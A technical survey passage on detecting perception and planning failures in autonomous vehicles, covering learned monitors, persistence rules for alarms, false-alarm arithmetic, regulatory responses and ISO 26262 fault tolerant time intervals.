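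Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, diagnose faults without extra sensors by moving the robot. Their software predicts what a set of reliability tests would show under each possible fault and chooses movements that make the predictions differ. For example, if a camera finds few recognisable points, the lens may be damaged or the camera may be facing a blank surface. Turning towards a more detailed area helps to tell which. The method assumes only one fault at a time, and the demonstration used a simulated space robot that could change its orientation. A car in traffic has much less freedom to move to test its sensors.

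### Dropping a sensor

If the monitor detects only that two sensors disagree, the vehicle may have to slow down or stop. If the monitor can also identify the faulty sensor, the fusion software can give it less weight or exclude it, and the vehicle may be able to continue with the others. Many fusion methods already reduce the influence of poor data. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can hide a sensor's decline without showing which sensor is faulty or why.

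The cause matters because some faults can be corrected without dropping the sensor. If a knock has turned the camera slightly, its images are still good, but its detections are all displaced and no longer match those from the radar or the lidar. Recalibration could correct this, whereas excluding the camera would throw away useful data. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors to detect calibration faults, checking each sensor's health to detect hardware damage and the effects of bad weather, and checking timestamps and frame order to detect software faults. Combined faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, are harder to recognise.

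Few public recordings have labels for faults other than bad weather, so developers have little data for testing such diagnosis. Possenti and colleagues therefore released software with 94 routines that add artificial faults to camera, lidar and radar data. They have not calibrated the severity of these faults against real damaged sensors, so tests with the software can show which faults a method handles badly but not how often it would fail on the road.

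The harm from wrongly rejecting a sensor depends on what that sensor reported. Suppose the monitor rejects the camera because it disagrees with the radar and lidar. If the radar and lidar detected a pedestrian and the camera did not, the pedestrian stays on the object list, which does little immediate harm even if no one is there. If only the camera detected the pedestrian, rejecting the camera removes the pedestrian from the list, and the vehicle might drive on towards them. An alarm that didn't identify the faulty sensor might have made the vehicle slow down instead.

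Excluding a faulty sensor leaves the system with less protection against the next fault, even if the sensor was identified correctly. With the camera excluded, only the radar and lidar remain. If they disagree, the monitor cannot determine from their current data which one is wrong.

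## Monitors trained to recognise failures in a sequence

A monitor trained on examples of failure might be able to flag a pedestrian whom the detector never reports, which a rule about detections can't do. To build one, developers run the detector on labelled recordings, mark the frames where it went wrong, and train a second model to tell those frames from the rest. The second model can use signs of failure that engineers wouldn't think to write into a rule.

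A monitor learns to recognise whatever its labels mark, which might be frames in which the detector missed an object, images that an attacker has altered, or the last two seconds before a collision. The examples of failure also come from one network. When a company retrains its detector, the mistakes change, so the company has to collect new examples or show that the old monitor still works.

### TRIM

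In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that reads the internal layers of CenterPoint, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. They left CenterPoint unchanged and took their labels from the nuScenes driving recordings. A frame counts as a miss if a labelled road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side has no detection of the same class within 3 metres. A frame can therefore count as a miss because CenterPoint reports a car 4 metres from its true position or because it doesn't report the car at all.

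The best version of the monitor works as follows:

1. CenterPoint processes a lidar sweep. Each of its layers produces a set of channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to different patterns in the scene. The monitor reads 128 channels from an early layer and 256 from a later one.
2. For each channel, it computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 5 × (128 + 256) = 1,920 numbers per frame.
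3. It puts these numbers in sequence with those from the three frames before.
4. A small temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters along the sequence and uses only present and past frames, turns them into a score between 0 and 1.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor reports that CenterPoint is probably missing something.

The temporal network runs in 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The five statistics record how strongly a channel responds but not where, so the monitor can't locate the missed object.

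Yatbaz and colleagues mainly measure how well the scores rank frames, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a miss scores higher than a randomly chosen frame without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 6,019 test frames, 918 of them with a miss, using four frames instead of one raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At the threshold that catches 95% of the misses, the false alarm rate fell from 81.8% to 75.9%.

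The improved monitor therefore still flags about three quarters of error-free frames. The last two columns below show the published rates applied to the test set's 5,101 error-free frames.

| Misses caught | False alarm rate | Error-free frames flagged | Share of flagged frames with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | about 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 0.502 | about 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.642 | about 3,270 | 20% |
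| 95% | 0.759 | about 3,870 | 18% |

A monitor that flagged every frame would be right 15% of the time. At the test's two frames per second, the 95% setting produces about three false flags every two seconds, so a car that slowed down for each one would hardly ever drive normally. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as a supporting signal that takes little compute, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

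The spacing of the frames also matters. They were half a second apart, so four of them span 1.5 seconds, long enough for a van to drive in front of a cyclist. Four successive sweeps of a lidar running at ten per second span only 0.3 seconds and would differ much less. Developers could feed the monitor every fifth sweep, but at 50 km/h the car travels 7 metres between those sweeps.

The gain from using a sequence is small and fragile. When the researchers also used a third layer, the sequence still improved AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692, but the false alarm rate at 95% recall stayed at about 0.83. They compared seven combinations of layers on the test scenes, and the headline figures come from the best one.

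### AD²

TRIM needs access to the detector's layers, but the monitor in *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) needs only camera images. It looks for signs that an attacker has disturbed the images. It protects *end-to-end* driving models, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands.

They first tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA. Transfuser's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 100 to 36 when an attack blurred one frame in eleven. At 20 frames per second, that is about two blurred frames per second. A persistence rule that required three bad frames in a row would never have raised an alarm. The scores are noisy because they come from a single 1.1-kilometre route. Interfuser, for example, scored 74 without an attack and 100 in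 some attacked runs.

AD² takes the current and previous images from three cameras whose views overlap. An image network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer, a network that relates every item in a set to every other, compares the three cameras. Another transformer compares the two moments. The last layer classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of three kinds of attack.

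The monitor classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, while CyberDet, an earlier detector with about 20 times as many parameters, classified 98.1% correctly. The 1,780 undisturbed samples produced no false alarms. If these samples are independent, the true false-alarm rate is below 0.17% with 95% confidence. At 20 frames per second, a rate of 0.17% would produce about 120 false alarms per hour.

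The test used a different route from the training data but the same three attacks. Sahu and colleagues also tried to detect disturbed images as anomalies, without training on examples of attacks. The blurred images stood out only partly, and the other two kinds looked like normal images. A new kind of attack could therefore go unnoticed.

It is also unclear how much AD² relies on consistency. Its designers intended it to detect when overlapping views or successive frames no longer fit together, but a network can recognise blur from a single image. In some samples both successive frames were disturbed, so a correct answer did not require a mismatch between them. If the images are fine but the driving model misjudges the scene, AD² has no disturbance to detect.

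### When the model outputs only a path

Most checks on tracks, object lists and classes need a list of detected objects. If a model outputs only a path, a monitor can still compare each path with the previous one. For example, a model might plan where the car will be in two seconds. Half a second later, it plans again, and the new path also includes a position for that same moment. After the monitor corrects for the car's own motion, the two positions should be close together.

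Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, turned this into a measure called trajectory prediction consistency. On nuScenes, their planner's successive paths differed by 0.30 metres at a one-second horizon and 0.78 metres at three seconds. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) uses the same measure and reports 1.60 metres at six seconds. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes a related score, "extended comfort", which penalises successive paths that imply different accelerations. These scores rate planners on a benchmark and don't raise alarms on the road. Song and colleagues also designed their planner to start from the candidate path closest to the previous one. This steadies the car, but it could also make a wrong path persist, and comparing successive paths would then miss the error.

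There is little evidence that the comparison works as an alarm. Outside driving, *ActProbe* (2026) uses the overlap between a robot's successive action plans as a sign of failure. For cars, the most direct test is in *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which ran three end-to-end models on simulated routes and recorded collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. One alarm measured changes in recent paths and control commands. Another, the paper's own method, was a probe, a small classifier trained to read the driving model's internal representations. An alarm counted if it came at most two seconds before the failure. *SRP* set the alarm thresholds on separate routes.

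| Driving model | Failures caught by path and control changes | Safe frames flagged | Failures caught by trained probe | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 60.1% | 4.3% | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| UniAD | 55.7% | 4.8% | 76.5% | 5.7% |
| VAD | 69.8% | 4.4% | 81.2% | 5.8% |

The simple comparison caught more than half the failures of every model, but each model had at most 44 failures, one per test route. At ten frames per second, flagging 4.3% of safe frames means a false flag every 2.3 seconds on average. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this method because a good planner changes its path abruptly when, for example, a child runs into the road. The method also misses failures in which the plan stays consistent, such as when a planner repeatedly predicts a path through a red light.

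Some newer models also put their reasons into words, which a monitor can compare with the scene and the planned path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which writes a short explanation, such as that it will keep its distance from the car ahead, and then outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They judged 50 of 150 explanations unreliable, mostly because the scene didn't support them. In one, the supposed car ahead was in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100 cases, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Nine of these 100 paths were unsafe, including seven of the 26 that didn't match their explanations.

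Their best monitor gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the explanation, the path and the path's distance from the lane centre. It flagged all seven mismatched unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. Without the lane information, it flagged five unsafe paths and 28 safe ones, partly because it mistook bends in the road for manoeuvres. In one case, the explanation described a move to the left and the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, but the road curved right and the car did move left within its lane. The comparison used explanations that people had already judged reliable, and in a moving car the system would have to select these itself.

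A monitor can also check the path against the road and the other traffic, without using the model's earlier paths or explanations. *Argus* (2025) checks each path for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling in a dangerous place, and hands control to a simpler driving program if it finds a hazard. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies its main model's paths. NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end model with a second, safety-certified perception and planning system. Such a monitor needs the positions of other road users to find a collision hazard. If it detects them itself, its object list allows the checks that the end-to-end model's output doesn't.

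### What a trained monitor has actually learned

A good score doesn't show that a monitor has learned to recognise failure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests several monitors trained to predict when VAD's planned path would differ from a human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor that read VAD's internal planning layer reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the planned path, the driving command and the car's own state, such as its motion, reached 0.924. Adding the internal layer to the second monitor's inputs didn't improve its score.

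The path is part of this error's definition, which gives the second monitor an advantage. The researchers therefore also tested both monitors on predicting when the planned path would touch the edge of the road, information that was not directly available to either monitor. The monitor using the internal layer scored 0.780, and the one using the simpler information scored 0.818. Liang and colleagues' probe beat its rivals on most measures, but none of those rivals used this combination of path, command and vehicle state.

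A more troubling result of the audit is that the driving command alone ("left", "right" or "straight") predicted errors in the car's heading with an AUROC of 0.795. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by recognising turns. Within sharp turns, where a warning would be most useful, all the monitors performed close to chance.

TRIM may have a similar weakness. CenterPoint's highest confidence score in a frame did worse than chance as a warning, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. If so, a monitor could rank frames fairly well just by recognising busy streets. Comparing TRIM with a count of reported objects would show how much of TRIM's score comes from recognising busy streets.

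### An attempt at readable rules

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to make a learned monitor explain itself. Theirs judges each image separately, not a sequence. It takes the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and measurements of image quality such as brightness and contrast, and sorts images into groups, each with a typical example. The groups are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to one to a greater or lesser degree. For a group with typical values p and spread σ, the degree of membership of an image with values o is

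μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²).

It is 1 for an image identical to the example and falls towards 0 as the image differs more. A learned rule then links each group to reliable or unreliable detection.

The monitor learned ten groups of images from street images and the errors of a detector called YOLOv5, and rated two of the groups unreliable. One consists of dark images of city streets on clear nights. A safety engineer can look at the example image, understand the rule and exclude those conditions from the vehicle's permitted use. The other consists of images of city streets on overcast days with particular values for brightness, contrast and clarity. It is harder to interpret because the rule doesn't show why those values cause errors.

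The monitor did very little as an alarm. The paper's results contradict the abstract's claim that it increased safety more than other monitors did. About 41% of the images within the permitted conditions contained a missed object. The monitor flagged roughly 4% of those images and 2.5% of the error-free ones. Random alarms caught about half of the errors, though they also rejected far more good images. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the misses that the researchers counted as hazardous because the missed car was in the vehicle's way. Misses in two out of five images left plenty of room for improvement, although Salvi and colleagues argue that excluding the unreliable conditions beforehand had left little.

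### Learned monitors or written rules

An alarm from a written rule identifies the object and the reason, such as a car that disappeared for two frames, and developers can keep the rule when they retrain the detector. TRIM has neither advantage, but it can respond to pedestrians CenterPoint has never detected. The published results don't separate such cases from those in which CenterPoint had detected the object earlier.

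A trained monitor doesn't always outperform a fixed formula that uses the same information. Liang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the measurements their formula uses to compare paths and commands. The classifier ranked frames better than the formula for DriveTransformer (an AUROC of 0.791 against 0.715), about as well for UniAD (0.749 against 0.751) and worse for VAD (0.790 against 0.810).

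A company that uses a learned monitor also has to show that the monitor itself is reliable. Waymo (2026) describes its own validation layer as AI-based, so the same requirement applies there. If neither the detector nor the monitor was trained on much snow, the detector may miss objects in snow and the monitor's scores may become meaningless at the same time. False-alarm rates can also vary when thresholds are fixed in advance. On new routes in the same simulator, Liang and colleagues' probe flagged between 2.7% (VAD) and 6.4% (DriveTransformer) of safe frames.

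Developers can rely less on the learned monitor by letting it add alarms but never cancel an alarm from a written rule. If it misses a failure, the vehicle is still at least as well protected as it would be with the rules alone. The monitor's false alarms still reach the vehicle, however, so a monitor with TRIM's error rates could at most prompt a mild response, such as a slightly larger following distance.

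## How many inconsistent frames should raise an alarm

Even a monitor much better than TRIM would raise too many false alarms if every inconsistent frame triggered an alarm. Suppose it checks ten frames a second, and 2% of error-free frames look inconsistent, for instance because a van briefly hides a pedestrian. An hour of error-free driving has 36,000 frames, so the monitor would raise 36,000 × 0.02 = 720 false alarms, or one every five seconds.

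A persistence rule reduces false alarms by making the monitor wait for more evidence. The simplest kind raises an alarm only after k inconsistent frames in a row. Uber's one-second pause before braking in the Tempe crash had the same purpose, but it used a fixed time instead of a frame count.

### Three in a row

Let F be the number of frames in an hour and p the share of error-free frames that look inconsistent. If each frame is independent of the others, the expected number of false alarms per hour is

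F · (1 − p) · pᵏ.

Here pᵏ is the probability of k inconsistent frames in a row, and 1 − p is the probability that the frame before them was consistent, so the formula counts each run only once. For three in a row, it gives 36,000 × 0.98 × 0.02³ = 0.28 false alarms an hour, or about one every three and a half hours.

The price is a longer detection delay. A real error need not look inconsistent in every frame, since a misplaced box that jumps around will sometimes land close to where the tracker expects it. Let q be the share of frames in which the error shows up. If these frames are also independent, the average number of frames before the alarm is

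(1 − qᵏ) / ((1 − q) · qᵏ).

With q = 0.8 and k = 3, the average time to an alarm is 0.488 / (0.2 × 0.512) = 4.8 frames, or 0.48 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 6.6 metres. About half of such errors raise the alarm after the minimum of three frames, but 4% take more than a second. If the error appears in only half the frames, the average rises to 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds.

Some errors end before the monitor has counted enough inconsistent frames to raise an alarm. An error that lasts five frames and has an independent 80% chance of showing up in each one triggers the three-in-a-row rule only 72% of the time. The monitor's recall therefore depends on the persistence rule as well as the consistency check.

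### Why false alarms come in bursts

The figure of 0.28 false alarms an hour is almost certainly too low, because neighbouring frames are not independent. A van that hides a pedestrian in one frame usually still hides her a tenth of a second later. Wet patches and low branches can disrupt a lidar check for much longer.

Let r be the probability that an inconsistent frame is the start of a longer run, meaning that the next frame is inconsistent too. The expected number of false alarms per hour becomes

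F · p · (1 − r) · rᵏ⁻¹.

The first part, F · p · (1 − r), is the number of bursts, and rᵏ⁻¹ is the share of bursts that last at least k frames. With r = 0.5, the same 720 inconsistent frames form 360 bursts. A quarter of these last at least three frames, which gives 90 false alarms an hour. This is more than 300 times as many as there would be if inconsistent frames occurred independently.

Waiting for more frames also helps less than the first formula suggests. If frames are independent, each extra frame cuts false alarms by a factor of 50, but with r = 0.5 it only halves them. With r = 0.8, moving from three frames to five reduces them from 92 an hour to 59. A faster camera doesn't solve the problem either. At 30 frames a second, three frames take a tenth of a second, but they resemble each other more closely, so r is probably higher.

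### Rules that allow gaps

A rule can also require M inconsistent frames among the last N, so one consistent frame doesn't reset the count. The table compares four rules at ten frames a second. The false alarm columns assume that 2% of error-free frames look inconsistent, and the last two columns assume a real error that shows up in 80% of frames.

| Rule | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, r = 0.5 | Average delay | Errors lasting five frames that raise an alarm |
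|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a row | 14 | 180 | 0.28 s | 94% |
| 3 in a row | 0.28 | 90 | 0.48 s | 72% |
| 3 out of 5 | 1.6 | 92 | 0.38 s | 94% |
| 5 in a row | 0.0001 | 23 | 1.03 s | 33% |

If inconsistent frames are independent, requiring 3 out of 5, which allows gaps, produces almost six times as many false alarms as requiring 3 in a row. If they come in bursts, the two rules produce nearly the same number, and 3 out of 5 is a tenth of a second faster. A developer who wrongly assumed independence could therefore reject the better rule.

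Converting frames into seconds also assumes that the frames arrive on time. In *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yano and Azumi (2026) describe a configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which a timer starts the tracking stage every 100 milliseconds. Processing times vary strongly with the scene, including the number of objects in it, so they conclude that developers can't rule out occasional missed deadlines. If a crowded street slowed the output to five frames a second, three frames in a row would take at least 0.6 seconds instead of 0.3. A rule that also sets a limit in seconds can treat late frames as a warning in themselves.

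### Ten frames out of fifteen

Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, used a rule of 10 out of 15 to study what happens when a memory bit gets stuck at the value 1 in the hardware that runs an object detector. They wanted to know whether the resulting errors would last long enough to matter to a tracker. They took about 0.5 seconds as the critical time for reacting to a persistent false object, and their recordings had 30 frames a second by their account, so

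N = 0.5 s × 30 frames/s = 15 frames.

The paper doesn't derive the 10 and describes the upper number as specific to the application. At ten frames a second, the same half-second holds five frames, so the closest equivalents are 3 or 4 out of 5.

If an error shows up in 80% of frames, a rule that requires 10 inconsistent frames out of 15 raises an alarm after 12 to 13 frames on average, or about 0.42 seconds. Requiring ten in a row would take about 42 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds. But the 15-frame window lasts half a second, which is the whole reaction time. Even if the error shows up in every frame, the 10-out-of-15 rule takes a third of a second to raise an alarm, which leaves only a sixth of a second for everything that follows.

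Qutub and colleagues applied the rule to each pixel of the image. A pixel counted as persistently occupied by a false object if such objects had covered it in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. To allow for movement, a pixel also counted if false objects had appeared often enough within 50 pixels of it. They then put 1,000 random faults into the stored weights of the YOLOv3 detector and another 1,000 into its intermediate results, one at a time, and ran each faulty detector on a sequence of 126 images.

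Faults were injected only into the bits where an effect was expected, and the results were rescaled to cover all 32 bits of each number. After rescaling, 3% of weight faults and 1.8% of faults in intermediate results produced a persistent false object. The false objects from weight faults covered more than 83% of the image on average. Persistent missed detections were much rarer.

In separate tests, the researchers flipped a bit for only one image, which can cause the kind of brief error a persistence rule should ignore. When such a flip in YOLOv3's intermediate results changed the detections, it added an average of 174 false objects on images from the same dataset. These would be gone in the next frame, so a rule of 10 out of 15 would discard them all.

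However, Qutub and colleagues used their rule to classify errors they had already found by comparing the detector with a fault-free copy, not to raise alarms.

### Monitoring the present, the past and the future

Persistence rules look only at frames that have already arrived. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose running monitors on three timescales:

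- Present-time monitoring checks the current input or output against fixed limits.
- Near-past monitoring looks for patterns that need several time steps to confirm, such as an output that starts to oscillate.
- Near-future monitoring follows the trend and warns if the output is about to cross a limit.

Suppose the gap between the camera's and the lidar's positions for a car grows by 0.2 metres per frame, and the limit is 1 metre. At 0.6 metres, a near-future monitor could warn that the gap will reach the limit in two frames. At ten frames a second, the warning would come 0.2 seconds earlier, but the monitor would also raise false alarms when a gap starts to grow and then closes again.

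Kaakai and Raffi care about persistent errors because engineers design safety-critical systems so that no single failure leads directly to a dangerous event. One wrong prediction should therefore be harmless, but the longer an AI component stays wrong, the more time there is for a second failure to coincide with it. This argument depends on the system being designed that way. If a car relies on one camera to find pedestrians, no other component can compensate for the camera's mistakes, and a short error at the wrong moment may be enough to cause a dangerous event.

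The only reported results are for present-time monitoring, because the other two kinds were still in development. The monitor was tested on weld inspection, not driving. A Renault factory uses cameras to inspect welds on rear axles, and the monitor flagged images that were too dark, too bright or blurred. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, it caught 90% to 100% of the badly disturbed images, depending on the type of disturbance, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. The evaluation measured whether the monitor recognised bad images, not whether it caught the weld classifier's mistakes, so it does not yet support the idea that combining timescales catches more errors.

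### What the vehicle does after an alarm

The acceptable number of false alarms depends mostly on what the vehicle does in response. The mildest response is to briefly give one sensor less weight in the fused estimate. If 90 false alarms an hour each do this for one second, they affect 2.5% of the driving time, and the passengers notice nothing. For this response, an alarm after two inconsistent frames in a row may be acceptable if the software keeps pedestrians on the object list even when only the sensor with reduced weight detected them.

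Slowing down affects the passengers and the traffic behind, but regulators already expect it as a response to poor sensing. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires the system's maximum operating speed to depend on the sensors' capability and the surrounding conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, lists a temporary speed reduction as a possible control strategy. A few gentle slowdowns an hour would probably be tolerable, but at 90 false alarms an hour, the car would slow down every 40 seconds.

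Handing over to a human works only if there is a driver and enough time. Under the UN regulation, the system issues a "transition demand" and performs a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't take over. Needless demands interrupt drivers, who may stop taking them seriously if they receive many. A driver may have been reading and needs time to look up and understand the situation, so a handover suits a problem such as a sensor that has become unreliable, but not a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The regulation doesn't treat the failure of one sensor as "severe" unless something else also affects safe operation, so such a failure doesn't automatically trigger the minimum risk manoeuvre.

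Fully automated vehicles may have nobody on board to take over. The European rules, as adopted in 2022, let a remote operator request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still, but they do not let the operator drive.

Of the four responses, stopping in a safe place is the most disruptive when the alarm is false. At 0.28 false alarms an hour, a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis that each drove ten hours a day would make about 2,800 needless stops a day. Some of these stops would create new hazards, since the UN regulation's list of possible stopping areas ranges from the hard shoulder to the car's own lane. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*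 summarises proposed guidance to accompany requirements for such systems. That guidance also leaves open where the car should end up, and its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

Yano and Azumi argue that the stop needs the highest priority for computing resources, because the vehicle will use it when its normal functions are failing. The Autoware configuration they describe keeps duplicates of the software for an emergency stop, some of them on a separate control unit. For this stop, the vehicle estimates its position from its own motion.

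Developers can use different rules for the four responses. Two inconsistent frames could reduce a sensor's weight, three out of five could slow the car, and a stop could require a longer count or a second, independent check. The early steps also make the later ones safer. Once the car has slowed from 50 to 30 km/h, it travels 0.8 metres during each further frame of waiting instead of 1.4.

Emergency braking fits badly into such a scheme, because a needless hard stop and a late one can both cause a collision. The UN regulation defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't avoid the collision. At that point, waiting for a fixed number of inconsistent frames may already take too long, and the limit has to be based on the time left before the vehicle reaches the hazard.

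### Unnecessary braking on American roads

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The case lasted more than four years. Drivers reported that their cars slowed suddenly on fast roads with nothing ahead in the lane while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced assistance features was active. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates.

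Complaints typically described a car losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph over two seconds, the middle of both ranges, is a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, well below an emergency stop. A car behind that kept its speed would get about 7 metres closer in that time. NHTSA identified no collisions and noted that drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which is not possible in an empty driverless taxi.

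NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla and announced the closure on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The regulator cited the low demonstrated hazard and a fall in reports from 45 in 2024 to 3 in the first half of 2026. In February and March 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem. NHTSA states that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

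The closing report doesn't identify the software error, so we can't tell whether a stricter persistence rule would have helped. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. A shadow can stay in view for many frames. If one caused a false detection that lasted as long as the braking, the detection would have spanned 10 to 30 frames at ten frames a second, enough to pass a rule requiring three in a row. Some of Tesla's data also matched the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which removed a sensor that could have contradicted the cameras.

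An earlier Tesla recall is more clearly related to consistency over time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, a communication fault could make the neural networks on one chip run "less consistently than expected". The networks could then output negative velocities for other vehicles, potentially triggering false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. A limit on how much another vehicle's velocity can change between frames might have caught such errors before the car braked.

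Harder braking can have worse results. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers a fleet of 258 automated vehicles, whose braking contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox recalled the software because it could make the vehicles brake unnecessarily hard, sometimes after wrongly predicting a collision. NHTSA closed the case in March 2025, after Zoox had updated all the vehicles. The contrast with Tesla suggests that a tolerable false alarm rate depends on how hard the vehicle brakes and who is behind it, so a rate that is acceptable for gentle slowing may be too high for hard stops.

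Regulators also investigate systems that may warn too rarely. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas with the company's Full Self-Driving software. The evaluation opened in October 2024 after crash reports. The software's monitor allegedly failed to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately.

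## Calculating how long an error may last

To know whether a persistence rule raises its alarm in time, developers must calculate how long a vehicle can act on a wrong prediction before a collision becomes unavoidable.

### Detection plus reaction

ISO 26262 expresses the available time as the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI), which runs from a fault to the earliest possible hazardous event. According to the standard's vocabulary, *ISO 26262 Part 1* (2018), two other intervals must fit inside it. The *fault detection time interval* runs from the fault to its detection. The *fault reaction time interval* runs from detection until the vehicle reaches a safe state or an emergency mode that keeps it safe temporarily.

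*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the standard's timeline for connected devices and marks four moments: the fault occurs at t₁, the monitor detects it at t₂, the reaction ends at t₃ and the FTTI ends at t₄. Detection takes t₂ − t₁ and reaction takes t₃ − t₂, so the safety mechanism works in time only if t₃ comes before t₄. A persistence rule delays t₂. The vocabulary allows a safety mechanism to register an error several times before it reacts, but all the waiting counts as detection time.

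The FTTI applies to a complete vehicle function, such as automated braking. Each component gets only a share of that time, and spreading a function over many components adds delays that use up more of it. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), a central computer shortens these delays but creates a single point of failure.

According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), ISO 26262 requires developers to identify the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how to do so. For neural networks, it is also unclear when the interval starts, because a network may miss a pedestrian without having a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing is broken. Engineers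 can still use the interval for an output insufficiency if they measure it from the first wrong output.

### A limit from the braking distance

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a system running at ten frames per second that misses an object from time t onwards. The car brakes fully when the monitor detects the error at t + Δ. If Δ is too long, even full braking can't prevent a collision.

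The longest acceptable Δ follows from the braking distance. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and a stationary obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead. The detector misses it from the first frame. The car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and should stop 4 metres short of the obstacle. Braking takes

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m,

which leaves 80 − 33.3 − 4 = 42.7 metres, or 2.13 seconds, before braking must begin. If the car needs 0.8 seconds after the alarm to process it and build up brake pressure, 1.33 seconds remain for detection. At ten frames per second, that is 13 whole frames.

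| Time | Distance to obstacle | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80 m | The detector first misses the obstacle |
| 1.33 s | 53.3 m | Latest moment for the alarm |
| 2.13 s | 37.3 m | Latest moment for full braking to begin |
| 5.47 s | 4 m | The car stands still |

In this calculation, the interval ends when the car passes the last point at which it can still brake in time. Engineers subtract the distances covered during the delay and braking from the distance to the collision point, then convert the remainder into time. Subtracting times instead gives the wrong answer, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one moving at constant speed. Here, the collision would happen after 4 seconds without braking, and subtracting 3.33 seconds of braking and 0.8 seconds of delay gives a negative result, although the car can stop with time to spare.

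A persistence rule has to meet the limit nearly every time, so its average delay is not enough to judge it by. If an error appears in each frame independently with 80% probability, a rule that requires it in five consecutive frames takes 1.03 seconds on average, which is within the limit, but needs more than 13 frames in 23% of cases. A rule that requires three consecutive frames needs more than 13 in only 1.5% of cases.

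The danger also grows gradually before the limit. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure a missed object by the braking it would demand at each moment. For a stationary object at distance R, with a reaction time t_r, their equations reduce to

a = v² / (2(R − v·t_r)).

Assuming the 0.3-second reaction time used by Kaul and colleagues and no safety margin, the car in the example must brake at 2.7 metres per second squared if it responds as soon as the obstacle comes into view. The required deceleration rises to 3.7 after one second, 5.9 after two seconds, and 10 after 2.7 seconds, which is the most that Kaul and colleagues assume a car can achieve.

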